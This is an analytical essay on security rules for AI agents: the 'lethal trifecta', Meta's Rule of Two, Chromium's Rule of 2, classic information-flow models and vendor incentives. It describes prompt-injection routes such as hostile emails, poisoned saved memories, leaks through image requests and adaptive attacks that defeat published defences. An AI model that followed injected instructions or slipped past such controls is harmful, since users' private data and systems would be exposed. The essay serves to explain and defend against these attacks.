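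The assistant still makes bookings, so in an ordinary sense it has all three properties, but Meta classes it as [AB] because a person approves each action. A developer could equally describe the same design as a supervised [ABC] agent, which the rule also permits. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the label whether software has removed a property or a person supervises its use.

The web research assistant [AC] fills out forms and sends requests to arbitrary addresses. Meta runs its browser in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no saved logins, and limits the assistant's private information to the user's initial prompt. That prompt could still reveal a lot, for example if the user asks for research on treatments for a named illness. This is presumably why Meta also wants developers to tell users how their data might be shared.

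The internal coding agent [BC] writes and runs code on a company's production systems. Meta wants it to work at scale with few human interruptions, so security depends on controlling what it reads. Software filters every data source by author lineage (a record of who wrote the material), and people review material blocked by mistake. This is probably the hardest of the three designs to get right. Source code has recorded authors, but a log file written by a trusted program may contain text that a stranger typed into a web form.

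### Supervision, sessions and the expiry clause

If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta's rule forbids the agent to act autonomously and requires, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta does not define "reliable", but it plans research on having oversight agents (other AI systems) give the approval. An attacker could try to manipulate those systems too. How well human approval works is a separate empirical question.

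The rule counts properties "within a session", which makes sense because hostile text and private data stay in the context window once the agent has read them. A developer can switch off C partway through a session, but switching off A or B at that point doesn't remove what the agent has already read.

The order of events therefore matters. Meta's example is an agent that starts in [AC], gathering material from the internet, and then makes a one-way switch, disabling communication before it opens internal systems. It ends up with hostile text and private data in the same context but can't send anything out. The opposite order fails because an agent that reads internal files before going online still has their contents in its context. Meta describes disabling only communication, but property C includes changing state, so the agent must also lose the ability to alter the internal systems it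 opens.

A new session is a clean start only if nothing carries over from the old one. A practitioner who annotated Meta's post asked whether "change state" included the agent's internal state, which they thought would be crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack in which hostile content got into ChatGPT's saved memories and affected the user's later conversations. An agent might satisfy the rule in each session and still carry an attacker's instruction from one to the next.

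The rule also applies only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Administrators lost this kind of scope condition when they copied NIST's password rule, but Meta put it in the rule's main sentence. However, Meta doesn't say what failure rate would count as reliable or who would decide when research has reached it. Someone could argue that a model that resists 99.5% of attempts already qualifies.

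Published test results alone would not settle whether the Rule of Two is obsolete. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which they revised repeatedly against each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the twelve had originally been published with attack success rates near zero, so anyone who relied on those figures might have declared the rule obsolete far too early.

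### The dispute over the word "safe"

Meta's post originally included a diagram of three overlapping circles, one for each property. It labeled the area where all three overlapped "Danger" and each area where only two overlapped "Safe".

Willison praised the Rule of Two in a post on 2 November 2025, then updated the post with an objection. He argued that combining untrusted input with the ability to change state is not safe, because such an agent may do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. He also recognized that an exception for this combination would make the rule lose its simplicity.

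The exception would split the rule in two. If untrusted input and the power to change state are never acceptable together, it no longer matters whether the agent also has property B. Counting all three properties would then matter only for external communication, where the rule is much the same as the original trifecta. A developer would have to remember the trifecta plus a separate ban on letting an agent change state after it has read untrusted input.

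Ayzenberg replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" for the user's security. Ayzenberg gave the example of an agent in a tight sandbox or isolated from production. Meta changed "Safe" to "Lower risk" in the diagram. One of the post's authors wrote on Hacker News that the criticism of the label was entirely valid, and that the rule describes a minimum bar, not a sufficient level of security.

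The reply answers Willison's counterexample by counting a system as sensitive if a hijacked agent could seriously damage it, which means the agent had property B all along. But this makes the rule harder to apply. For example, a bot that answers strangers' questions from a company's public social media account may hold no private data, so a developer going only by the name of property B could easily class it as [AC]. Ayzenberg's reading gives the bot all three properties, because the account counts as a sensitive system if a hijacked bot could publish anything in the company's name. The developer therefore has to work out the possible damage before counting properties, which is part of the analysis that a rule of thumb was supposed to make unnecessary.

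Part of the objection still holds. Ayzenberg's test concerns outcomes for the agent's own user, but Meta's research assistant submits forms on other people's live websites. If hijacked, it could fill those sites with spam without harming its user. Meta is consistent in listing the spread of spam among the threats the rule doesn't cover, but "lower risk" then means lower risk to the user.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

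Meta took the name and the form of its rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's developers added their version to the project's security documentation in 2019, according to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells anyone writing code for the browser to pick no more than two of:

- untrustworthy inputs
- an unsafe implementation language
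- high privilege

An unsafe language is one such as C or C++, in which a programming error can let malformed input corrupt the program's memory. An attacker may then be able to take over the program. The developers had good evidence that this was the right problem to address. In March 2019, all but about five of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs obviously came from memory corruption. Meta's post has no comparable count of agent failures.

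Chromium also explains how to remove each condition. A developer can write the code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, or run it in a sandboxed process with few privileges. An input counts as trustworthy only if the browser can prove cryptographically that it came from a business the developer can trust. This test is far stricter than Email-Bot's "close friends" test.

Another technique is to convert a dangerous input into a simpler one. A sandboxed process can decode a complicated image file into a plain grid of pixels and pass only the grid to the more privileged browser process. Even if the image hijacks the sandboxed process, the grid is too simple to do much harm. An email agent could do the same by having an isolated model read a stranger's message and return only a date. A free-text summary would be less safe because it could also contain instructions.

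The document names exceptions, such as one library for matching text patterns that has withstood years of hostile testing. It also cites existing code that breaks the rule, including the networking process on Windows, which runs without a sandbox by default. Chromium's security team generally refuses to approve a new feature that meets all three conditions, and Chromium's developers acknowledge that this prevents some features from shipping.

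The analogy with agents fails for the implementation language, because a browser developer can rewrite a component in Rust but an agent developer has no comparably safe replacement for a language model. If the model is the unsafe component, every agent already meets one of Chromium's three conditions, and the rule allows it only one of the other two, untrustworthy input or high privilege. Meta instead leaves the model out of the count and divides privilege into access (B) and action (C), which makes its rule more permissive than the Chromium rule it imitates.

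### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, recommends that every program and user operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Restricting privileges also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone investigates how a privilege was misused.

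Least privilege limits an agent's permissions to what its task requires, whereas the Rule of Two limits which permissions can be combined, whatever the task. An agent can pass either test and fail the other, so Meta has good reason to call its rule a supplement. Email-Bot needs to read, search and send for its job, so it may satisfy least privilege while having all three dangerous properties. A research assistant with no private data might satisfy the Rule of Two while holding a dozen tools it never uses.

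Saltzer and Schroeder also define confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. An [AB] agent is supposed to achieve this. They also list the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Neither the lethal trifecta nor the Rule of Two includes this principle, but both depend on it. For example, if a developer blocks outgoing email but overlooks image loading, the agent can still leak data through image requests.

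They also warned that concentrating narrowly on protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", may produce false confidence in the system as a whole. The trifecta's logic is impossible to defeat in this sense, because a successful attack shows only that the developer miscounted how many of the three capabilities the agent had.

### What the information-flow models add

The closest ancestors of both rules are mathematical models of where information may travel inside a computer. Bell and LaPadula began this work for military systems in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). They wanted to certify that no security compromise would occur within the computer, and insisted on certainty rather than probability.

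Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives the later, standard form of their model. Every program *s* and every file *o* has a security label λ, such as Secret or Unclassified. Two conditions apply:

- *s* may read *o* only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o)
- *s* may write to *o* only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o)

A program running at the Secret level can therefore read Unclassified files but cannot write to them. Sandhu explains the need for the second condition with an example in which a trusted employee uses a text editor without knowing that its supplier has built in a hidden function that copies secret files. Since nobody can be sure what a program does internally, the model assumes that anything a program reads may end up in anything it writes. A hijacked email assistant poses the same risk, although it may have been harmless until it read a malicious email.

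This model is stricter than the trifecta. It bars a program that can read secrets from writing to a public place, even if the program has read nothing hostile. Meta's [BC] configuration would break this rule if the agent could send anything outside the company, because it relies on the AI model behaving well as long as its inputs are clean.

Bell and LaPadula's conditions protect secrecy but not accuracy. An Unclassified program may write to a Secret file, and so could damage it. K. J. Biba proposed a companion model for integrity, which Sandhu also describes. With ω as the integrity label, the conditions run the other way:

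- *s* may read *o* only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o)
- *s* may write to *o* only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o)

Under Biba's model, a program that reads low-integrity material, such as a stranger's email, must run at low integrity and cannot alter anything that has to stay accurate. The model therefore forbids the combination that Willison objected to, whether or not private data is involved. It is also consistent with Ayzenberg's reply, since the program may still write to places where accuracy doesn't matter.

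The Rule of Two can be seen as combining a secrecy problem and an integrity problem in a single count of three properties. Sandhu shows why it helps to keep the two problems separate. If a system uses one label for both, the secrecy and integrity models together allow a program to read and write only at its own level, so no information can move between levels. With separate labels, a system can let private data go to one set of places and a stranger's text to another.

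The formal models also specify how to label combined data. Dorothy Denning's definition of an information-flow policy, as Sandhu presents it, has a set of labels, a relation that defines which label may flow to which, and an operator that gives the label of any combination. A document that draws on salary records and medical records carries the restrictions of both. By the same reasoning, a summary based on private correspondence and a stranger's message is both private and untrusted, and so is any file the agent saves it in. The slogans classify agents but include no procedure for labelling their output.

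This gap matters when agents share files. Suppose an [AC] research agent saves its notes in a company folder and a [BC] coding agent later reads them. Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two on its own, but a stranger's text has now reached an agent that can change production systems. A filter based on author lineage may not help if it records the research agent as the author.

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), dealt with a similar problem among financial analysts. An analyst may choose to read the confidential plans of either of two competing oil companies, but after reading one company's plans must not see the other's. Permission therefore depends on what the analyst has already read, so the computer has to record what each user has read.

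Brewer and Nash attached the record to each person rather than each running program, because an analyst could otherwise open one company's files in one program and its rival's in another. Meta's rule applies its count to each session, which allows much the same workaround if anything passes between sessions. Brewer and Nash also blocked leaks through intermediaries. If one analyst copied an oil company's data into a bank's file, a colleague working for a rival oil company and the same bank could read it there. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash let an analyst write to one company's files only if the analyst could not read another company's undisguised data.

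Even the formal models have gaps. McLean (1987) pointed out that Bell and LaPadula's definition of a secure system did not prohibit changing the labels, and that a model that never allowed this would be too restrictive to use. Sandhu notes that the model does not cover covert channels, in which a program signals indirectly, for example by using up memory in a pattern that another program can observe. But these gaps are easier to find because the models define exactly which operations they control.

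Applying such a model to an agent is difficult for the same reason that prompt injection is difficult to prevent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends tracking information flow, but notes that a language model mixes all its inputs, so nobody can yet tell which of them influenced a particular sentence of output. The cautious solution is to give everything the agent writes the combined label of everything it has read. After reading one private email and one message from a stranger, the agent could no longer write to the outside world or change anything that has to stay accurate. Developers who want a more useful agent have to decide which flows to allow, and neither slogan provides a method for deciding.

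## Why short, memorable rules are adopted

Researchers had worked out how to keep private data and untrusted input apart decades before anyone built an AI agent, yet people who worry about agents mostly quote the trifecta and the Rule of Two. Four explanations are plausible. The wording may be easy to remember, people may have more security advice than they can use, organisations may copy one another when nobody knows what works, and simple rules may do better than complicated ones when data are scarce. Each explanation has some supporting evidence, but most of it concerns why people repeat a rule rather than whether they then build their agents differently.

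### A name nobody can guess

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" and expected people to understand it because the attack has the same root cause as SQL injection. In the notes to an August 2025 talk, Willison explains that people who hear a new term guess its meaning, and if the guess seems obvious, they don't look for the original definition. People who had never heard of SQL injection assumed that "prompt injection" meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which is jailbreaking. Willison wrote a post about the difference but says nobody read it.

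Willison's usual example may have made it harder to tell prompt injection from jailbreaking. In it, a translation app adds the user's text to its own instruction, and the user types a new instruction instead of text to translate. The app mixes trusted and untrusted text, as Willison's definition of prompt injection requires, but the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak.

Willison chose the name "lethal trifecta" because people can't guess what it means. A listener can tell that it refers to three bad things but has to look them up, and a search should lead to Willison's description. For anyone who follows horse racing, the name also hints that the danger requires all three together, because a trifecta bet pays only if all three picks are right.

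Willison thinks the name "lethal trifecta" has kept its meaning much better than "prompt injection". A September 2025 article in *The Economist* is a small test of this, because it used both terms. Willison (2025), in *Why AI systems might never be secure*, a blog entry with the same title as the article, calls it the clearest explanation so far in a mainstream publication. The article's subtitle correctly presents the trifecta as a set of conditions. But its example of prompt injection is DPD, a delivery firm that switched off its customer service bot after customers found that it would swear on command. The customers gave the commands themselves and the firm was merely embarrassed, so by Willison's current definition this was a jailbreak. The article used the newer term correctly but misused the older one, three years after it was coined. However, the journalist had interviewed Willison,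 unlike most people who hear the phrase "lethal trifecta".

### Rhymes and threes

The psychologists Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh tested whether rhyme makes a statement seem more true. They collected 30 rhyming aphorisms that their participants did not know. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, they then replaced the last word of each with a synonym, so that "Caution and measure will win you treasure" ended in "riches". McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) found that people understood both versions equally well but judged the rhyming ones more accurate. In their follow-up paper, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), this advantage shrank when they cautioned participants to separate an aphorism's wording from its meaning.

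Neither agent rule rhymes, so these experiments show only that form can make a claim more believable. Familiarity is probably more relevant. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh report that American students rate the saying that opposites attract as more accurate than an unfamiliar sentence with the same meaning. The saying is still reputed to be true despite contrary research and a familiar proverb that contradicts it. Willison has made the trifecta familiar through repetition. *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* lists the entries on Willison's blog that had used the label by September 2026. If security rules work like proverbs, that repetition would make the trifecta seem truer even to people who had never checked the argument.

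Marginal Revolution's *Make three claims when trying to persuade* (2014) reports a paper by Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson on how many positive claims an advertiser should make about a product. People's impressions improved up to the third claim, but a fourth made them sceptical of all the claims. The same effect might explain the appeal of the trifecta and the Rule of Two, which each have three parts, though this is speculative.

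This explanation doesn't fit the trifecta very well. According to *In Marketing Three's a Charm*, an article from the business association CBIA, the effect disappears when the audience thinks the source isn't trying to persuade anyone. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced the effect only among consumers who were not picturing the product. A study described by the Rotman School of Management points the opposite way. Mock jurors read one, four or seven arguments for each side, and the more arguments the prosecution had, the guiltier they found the defendant. The trifecta's three conditions are also parts of a single claim rather than separate arguments for it, and there are three because a theft of data requires all of them.

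*"Top 10" reasons*, by Weaver, Hock and Garcia, examines lists of ten reasons to stop smoking, vote or exercise, drawn up by government agencies and a non-profit. The lists mixed some moderately good reasons with strong ones, and across four studies the moderately good reasons made the lists less persuasive. This is a useful lesson for security guidance, which often contains a similar mix.

### Too much advice

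*A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (Redmiles, Warford and colleagues, 2020) measured how much advice ordinary computer users face. The researchers collected the top results for security search queries written by 50 people, then added pages from sites that security specialists and librarians recommended. The documents contained 374 different pieces of advice, 205 of them from the US government alone.

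The researchers then asked 1,586 users how hard each piece of advice would be to follow, and 41 security professionals whether it would work. The professionals judged 89% of the advice effective and placed 118 of the 374 items among the top five things a user should do. Users placed 146 items among their top three. The two groups' priorities had little or nothing in common.

Some of this excess comes from the method. The professionals rated items separately and each saw about 38 on average, so nobody compared all 374. Three Google researchers, Robert Reeder, Iulia Ion and Sunny Consolvo, had earlier avoided this problem by asking 231 security experts for the three pieces of advice they would give someone who wasn't technical. They got 152 different answers. The most popular, keeping software up to date, came from only 90 of the 231. Some answers were hard to reconcile, since some experts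 advised avoiding links in email from strangers and others advised avoiding all links in email. The IEEE Computer Society quotes the researchers' suggestion that security may be "simply too complex" for a small set of advice.

Redmiles and colleagues suspect that the list keeps growing because nobody can prove any advice useless. Without measurements of how often people who follow it are hacked, experts assume that everything helps a little. In 2019, two years after NIST had advised against scheduled password changes, the researchers asked experts about the advice to keep a password until it is compromised, and every expert who rated it called it harmful.

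Correct advice can also be hard to use. All the experts who rated "Apply the highest level of security that's practical" agreed with it, and their median estimate was that it would halve a user's risk, but users rated it among the hardest advice to act on. Across the whole collection, people were more likely to report following advice that scored well on ease and priority. This is the best evidence that a rule spreads when people can apply it quickly, although it is self-reported and comes from home users choosing passwords, not developers designing agents.

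Overload can explain why developers want a short rule, but not why they settled on the trifecta when they had alternatives. On 15 June 2025, the day before the trifecta post, Willison reviewed *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025), which sets out a much longer framework. A few days earlier he had reviewed *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, whose main principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

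That principle also fits in one sentence, and it covers the destructive actions that the trifecta leaves out. Willison called it "rock solid advice". But it has no name, and the trifecta, not this principle, reached *The Economist*. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as there is in this history, because the same writer presented all three ideas to the same readers within a few days. It is still imperfect, because the trifecta post addressed people who combine other companies' tools, a larger audience than developers, and Willison had more reason to promote it afterwards.

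### Copying under uncertainty

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organisations in the same field become so alike. They argued that laws and powerful partners force organisations to conform, and that professionals with the same training bring the same habits wherever they work. Organisations also copy others that seem legitimate or successful, they argued, especially when they understand their own technology poorly or have unclear goals. Copying takes little effort, and an organisation that has followed a respected example can defend itself more easily if something goes wrong.

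Agent security meets those conditions, and respected names appear in the history of its rules. Alex Russell told Willison about Chromium's Rule Of 2, and Willison posted it in August 2025 as a similar idea to the trifecta. Eleven weeks later, Meta credited both rules as inspirations. A security blogger who annotated Meta's post liked the parallel with Chromium and found the name "more down to earth" than the trifecta. The blogger was also pleased that the company described prompt injection as unsolved, after months of laboratories and app developers suggesting they could fix it. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison similarly welcomed the conclusion because it came from "another major research lab", though the argument itself was no stronger than before.

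Meta did more than copy the trifecta. It added state changes to the conditions, limited the rule to a session and gave it an expiry clause, none of which was necessary if it only wanted to look respectable. The many businesses that later reproduced Meta's three properties came closer to imitation, but they may also have been acting sensibly. Meta employs people who study attacks on agents, so a small company with no such staff learns something from its recommendations. Showing that these businesses were only imitating Meta would require cases in which a company followed the rule despite having good evidence of its own that it was wrong for its agents.

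### When a simple rule does better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules are sometimes more accurate than complicated methods, as well as quicker. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explain this by dividing the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a method makes because it is too simple to match the world, however much data it has. Variance is the error that comes from fitting a method to one sample when another sample would have produced a different fit. Noise is the error that no method can predict. A complicated method usually has less bias, but it has more quantities to estimate, and it estimates them badly when there are few data. Simple rules therefore tend to predict better when the future is uncertain, many factors matter and past cases are few. Complicated methods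 should predict better when the world is stable and data are plentiful.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England applied this reasoning to financial regulation in "The dog and the frisbee", a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant, without solving the equations of the frisbee's flight. Bank regulators, by contrast, required banks to weight each asset by an elaborate estimate of its risk. Haldane and Madouros found that, among large banks before the 2008 crisis, a simple ratio of capital to total assets distinguished those that later failed from those that survived better than the risk-weighted ratio did.

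Data on attacks against agents are scarce. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that the best-known examples are still research demonstrations. McKerchar also cites a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious prompt injections on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026, though these attempts did not necessarily lead to breaches.

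Defences tuned to known attacks have failed much as Gigerenzer would predict. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defences, five of which had a 0% attack success rate against a fixed set of attacks. Automated adaptive attacks succeeded against those five at rates between 71% and 99%. This resembles a model that fits past data too closely, except that the attackers were also looking for weaknesses. Willison concluded that the paper made a strong case for the Rule of Two as the best practical advice available.

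Gigerenzer's argument applies only partly to security, because attackers adapt to the rules they face, while a frisbee does not change course in response to the dog. Critics of Haldane's simple ratio make the related point that a bank that needs the same capital for every asset has a reason to buy riskier ones. The trifecta rule resists adaptation because it removes a condition the attack needs, not for statistical reasons.

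Gigerenzer's work does support counting conditions instead of estimating the probability of an attack, because the data for a good estimate don't exist. Haldane and Madouros were also able to check their ratio against banks that had failed. Nobody has run a similar check on agents that follow the Rule of Two and agents that break it.

### From a blog post to a laboratory's guide

Willison's June 2025 post introduced the trifecta as a claim about data theft only, and Willison stated that limit outright in the August talk. *The Economist*'s first article kept the three conditions and quoted Willison's admission that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way.

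Within a week the newspaper published a second article, *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, which kept the name but changed the remedy. Willison (2025) quotes its argument that Victorian engineers overbuilt their structures because they could not trust their iron, and that AI engineers should allow for failure in the same way. Willison agreed that engineers should build tolerances and redundancy into systems that use language models, but he rejected this approach for security, because an attacker will find the one attempt in a hundred that works. The Victorian engineers had no attacker searching their structures for weak points. Redundancy still has some value, and Meta also calls layered defences critical. But a reader of the second article could learn the phrase and still believe that several imperfect filters would be enough.

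Meta's version in October had more qualifications than the original, including a warning that following the rule is not a "finish line". They did not all survive the next few months:

- Evoke Security (2025), writing nine days after Meta, kept the main caveat. It called the rule a good starting point but not enough, and told readers to draw up an inventory of each AI workflow and study the threats to it.
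- A repost of Meta's article from 4 November still describes the combinations of two properties as "Safe", a label that Meta has since replaced.
- Xano, a company that sells software development tools, promotes a video about using the rule "to eliminate the vulnerability". Meta promised only to reduce the severity of the risk.
- Phoenix, in *The Lethal Trifecta*, a developer's summary, states that any two of the three conditions "are survivable". Willison had claimed only that removing one prevents the theft of data.

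McKerchar's article is careful, but it too leaves out details of the Rule of Two. It gives the rule in one sentence, without the limit to a session, the exception for supervised agents or the expiry clause. It also shortens the third property to "changing state externally", which taken literally leaves out an agent that only sends data. McKerchar had not forgotten the missing material, though, and deals with some of it elsewhere, for example by advising companies to log everything an agent writes to its permanent memory.

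McKerchar's larger change is to the purpose of the rules. Willison wanted people to avoid the trifecta, but McKerchar writes that the agents companies want have all three properties, and calls this "the architectural cost of usefulness". McKerchar therefore assumes that attackers will take over the model and recommends seven ways to contain the damage. *The Economist* had already observed that companies were releasing new tools with the trifecta built in. Much of the industry now uses the phrase to name a risk it has decided to take, and some of those who repeat it also sell protection against that risk.

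OpenAI's August 2026 guide, by contrast, contains much of the idea but uses neither name. It warns that access to sensitive data "paired with external send" creates a path for disclosure, and tells security teams to test tools in combination as well as separately. That warning covers two of the trifecta's three conditions, and the guide covers the third with a general principle, to assume that whatever the agent reads is untrusted. A developer who accepts that assumption doesn't have to judge which content to trust. The guide doesn't credit Willison or Meta, and OpenAI could easily have reached the idea independently, because security engineers have worried since the 1970s about programs that read secrets and write elsewhere.

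### Telling memorable from useful

OpenAI has followed the practice without using the name "Rule of Two", which suggests that people don't adopt a rule only because it is memorable. Its guide is one example. An earlier one is its Atlas browser, whose controls OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described nine days before Meta published the Rule of Two. Users could run the agent logged out of their accounts, which removes its access to private data. Stuckey recommended the logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, which reduces untrusted input. Willison discusses Stuckey's message in the same series as *New prompt injection papers*.

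Vendors were also removing one of the three conditions two years before anybody called it part of a trifecta. Willison's list of data-stealing flaws goes back to April 2023, and he reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Engineers evidently found the measure useful without a slogan. The slogan may have widened its audience by reaching people who had never had to fix such a flaw.

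A direct test would copy the rhyme experiments. Researchers could give two groups of developers the same rule in different words, using the name "lethal trifecta" for one group and a plain sentence with the same three conditions for the other. Weeks later, they could ask both groups to review several agent designs, including some where the obvious answer is wrong, such as an agent that can't send email but can load images from any address. If the first group remembered the rule better but approved just as many dangerous designs, the name would be helping the rule spread but not helping developers apply it.

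Researchers could also look at what adopters do when the rule turns out to be wrong for a case. Someone who values it as a tool has a reason to amend it, as Meta did when it added state changes, while someone who values its brevity has a reason to leave it alone. Willison was also tempted to keep Meta's rule short when he considered an exception to it.

The timing of adoption would also help show why companies adopt a rule. Companies that copy prestigious names should adopt it soon after a firm like Meta endorses it, whereas companies that respond to evidence should do so after a breach or a new test result. But the most important dates are only three weeks apart. *The Attacker Moves Second* came out on 10 October 2025 and Meta's post on 31 October, and Willison recommended both in the same blog entry, so a company that adopted the Rule of Two that November could have been responding to either.

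## How vendors' interests shape the rules

Companies that build agents or sell protection for them write much of the advice on agent security. Meta published the Rule of Two, OpenAI published a guide for security chiefs, and McKerchar's account of the trifecta appeared on a security company's website. Commercial interests affect which measures become products, which stay optional, and who bears the loss when an agent leaks data, though advice from a company with something to sell can still be right. Buyers have trouble noticing this influence because they can't easily tell whether a security measure works.

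### A market where neither side can judge the goods

The standard economic account of markets in which sellers know more than buyers comes from George Akerlof, whose example was used cars. The owner knows whether a car is a "lemon" and the buyer doesn't, so the owner of a good car can't get its true value. Anderson and Moore see aspects of the same problem in the market for security software. *The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) disagrees, arguing that the seller of a security product usually doesn't know how good it is either.

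Grigg starts with what a buyer would need to know. Suppose that an attack costs *C* and has probability *p*, so the expected loss is *C × p*. A product reduces the cost of an attack by a fraction *S* and its probability by a fraction *s*. Its benefit is then

b = C × p × (S + s − S × s)

For example, a theft of customer data might cost a company $1 million and have a 10% chance of happening this year. A filter that lowers the chance to 5% is worth $50,000 to the company, and one that lowers it to 9.5% is worth $5,000. If the price is $20,000, only the first is worth buying, so the company needs to know how much the filter lowers the chance of theft.

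Grigg compares this to buying a burglar alarm. The owner can check that the alarm beeps, but has no realistic way to test whether it keeps burglars out. A hired burglar might be incompetent or dishonest, and the next real one will look for a different gap. The seller can't run that test either, which puts security in the last box of Grigg's table:

| | Buyer can judge quality | Buyer cannot |
|---|---|---|
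| **Seller can judge quality** | Ordinary goods | Used cars ("lemons") |
| **Seller cannot** | Insurance ("limes") | Security ("silver bullets") |

Insurance is the reverse of used cars because customers are supposed to know their own risks better than the insurer does.

The history of prompt injection defences mostly supports Grigg. *The Attacker Moves Second* broke published defences, and the researchers who designed them evidently hadn't known how weak the defences were. But sellers do sometimes know more than buyers. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had found a way to make Claude leak personal details through its web-fetching tool. Anthropic paid no bounty because, it said, it had already found the flaw itself. Until it fixed the flaw, Anthropic knew more about it than its customers did, just as Akerlof's car owner knows more about the car than a buyer does.

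Grigg also explains why companies that can't judge security products end up buying the same ones. After a breach, bad publicity can cost the victim more than the theft, and competitors protect themselves by pointing to a measure they have that the victim lacked. Suppose three companies each use a different product. Each can be blamed for lacking the other two, so if the products cost less than the bad publicity would, all three companies will buy all three. The resulting "best practices" may have little to do with security, and they change slowly because adding a fourth product raises everyone's costs and dropping one invites criticism.

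This model fits the password composition rule, which many organisations kept long after evidence showed it was a poor one. But Grigg admits that the evidence for the model is anecdotal. In Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), Grigg cites a Forrester survey that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned. Nearly every company surveyed rated its controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Grigg concedes that this doesn't settle the disagreement with Anderson, because it shows only that buyers don't know how effective their controls are.

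Grigg's model also treats the first choice of a product as more or less random. That is wrong for the trifecta, because anyone can check its logic. The model explains better why a company would keep a rule than why it would choose one.

### Meta's recommended tools

Near the end of its post on the Rule of Two, Meta recommends its own Llama Protections. They include LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several protections for an agent, and Prompt Guard, which flags text that may be a prompt injection. The Rule of Two exists because nobody can yet detect prompt injection reliably. Meta offers the tools as a complement to the rule, so recommending a detector doesn't contradict it. LlamaFirewall is open source, so Meta gains more influence than licence fees from it.

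Meta's plans create a sharper conflict of interest. Meta hopes LlamaFirewall will eventually be able to give the approval that an agent with all three properties needs. If Meta also decided when LlamaFirewall was reliable enough, developers could use Meta's product to run agents that Meta's rule now restricts. For now, Meta prefers ordinary software restrictions and human approval, and developers can get both without using anything from Meta. The argument for the rule doesn't depend on Meta's recommendation of LlamaFirewall.

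### Lockdown Mode

A vendor can also build a rule into its product and leave it switched off. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting in February for companies, schools and healthcare organisations. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones.

Lockdown Mode limits the trifecta's third condition, a way to communicate externally. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off agent mode and the Deep Research tool and stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web. These structural limits give an injected instruction fewer ways to send anything out, but OpenAI explains on its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that the instruction can still reach the model and distort its answer.

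Willison liked the design because it doesn't depend on another AI model to spot attacks. He also pointed out that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect data against a determined attacker.

OpenAI said at launch that most users don't need Lockdown Mode and that it was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams. Its help page now describes the intended users as people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection, a description that could include anyone who has connected a mailbox.

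Leaving the setting off is reasonable if few users ever face a serious attack, because making everyone give up live browsing and agents would then be a large sacrifice for little added security. But OpenAI also has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, because the setting disables many of the features that make ChatGPT an agent. If OpenAI has misjudged the risk, its users lose the data. Users also have to know about prompt injection before they would think to look for the setting.

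OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will stop data from getting out, and it names enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of features as remaining risks. A user with a personal account can turn the mode off for a single chat. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workspaces that a company manages, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so administrators must decide which ones are safe.

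### Who has to avoid the combination

Those administrators now have to solve part of OpenAI's problem by working out, for each app, whether an attacker could see the effects of anything ChatGPT writes there. MCP users have a similar task but less training. They choose which servers to connect and must notice when the combination creates the trifecta.

Users can't always avoid the trifecta by being careful about which tools they combine, because a single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison cites a report by the security company Invariant Labs on GitHub's official MCP server, which let an agent read issues that strangers had posted, open the user's private repositories, and propose changes in public. Notion, a note-taking and document service, released agents in September 2025 that could connect to Gmail, GitHub and other services. Willison objected that Notion let end users decide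 whether to enable these connections when they were unlikely to understand the threat.

OpenAI tells corporate customers that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". When a provider runs the agent, OpenAI makes the provider responsible for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate. The customer decides who may use the agent, what it can access, and when a person must approve its actions.

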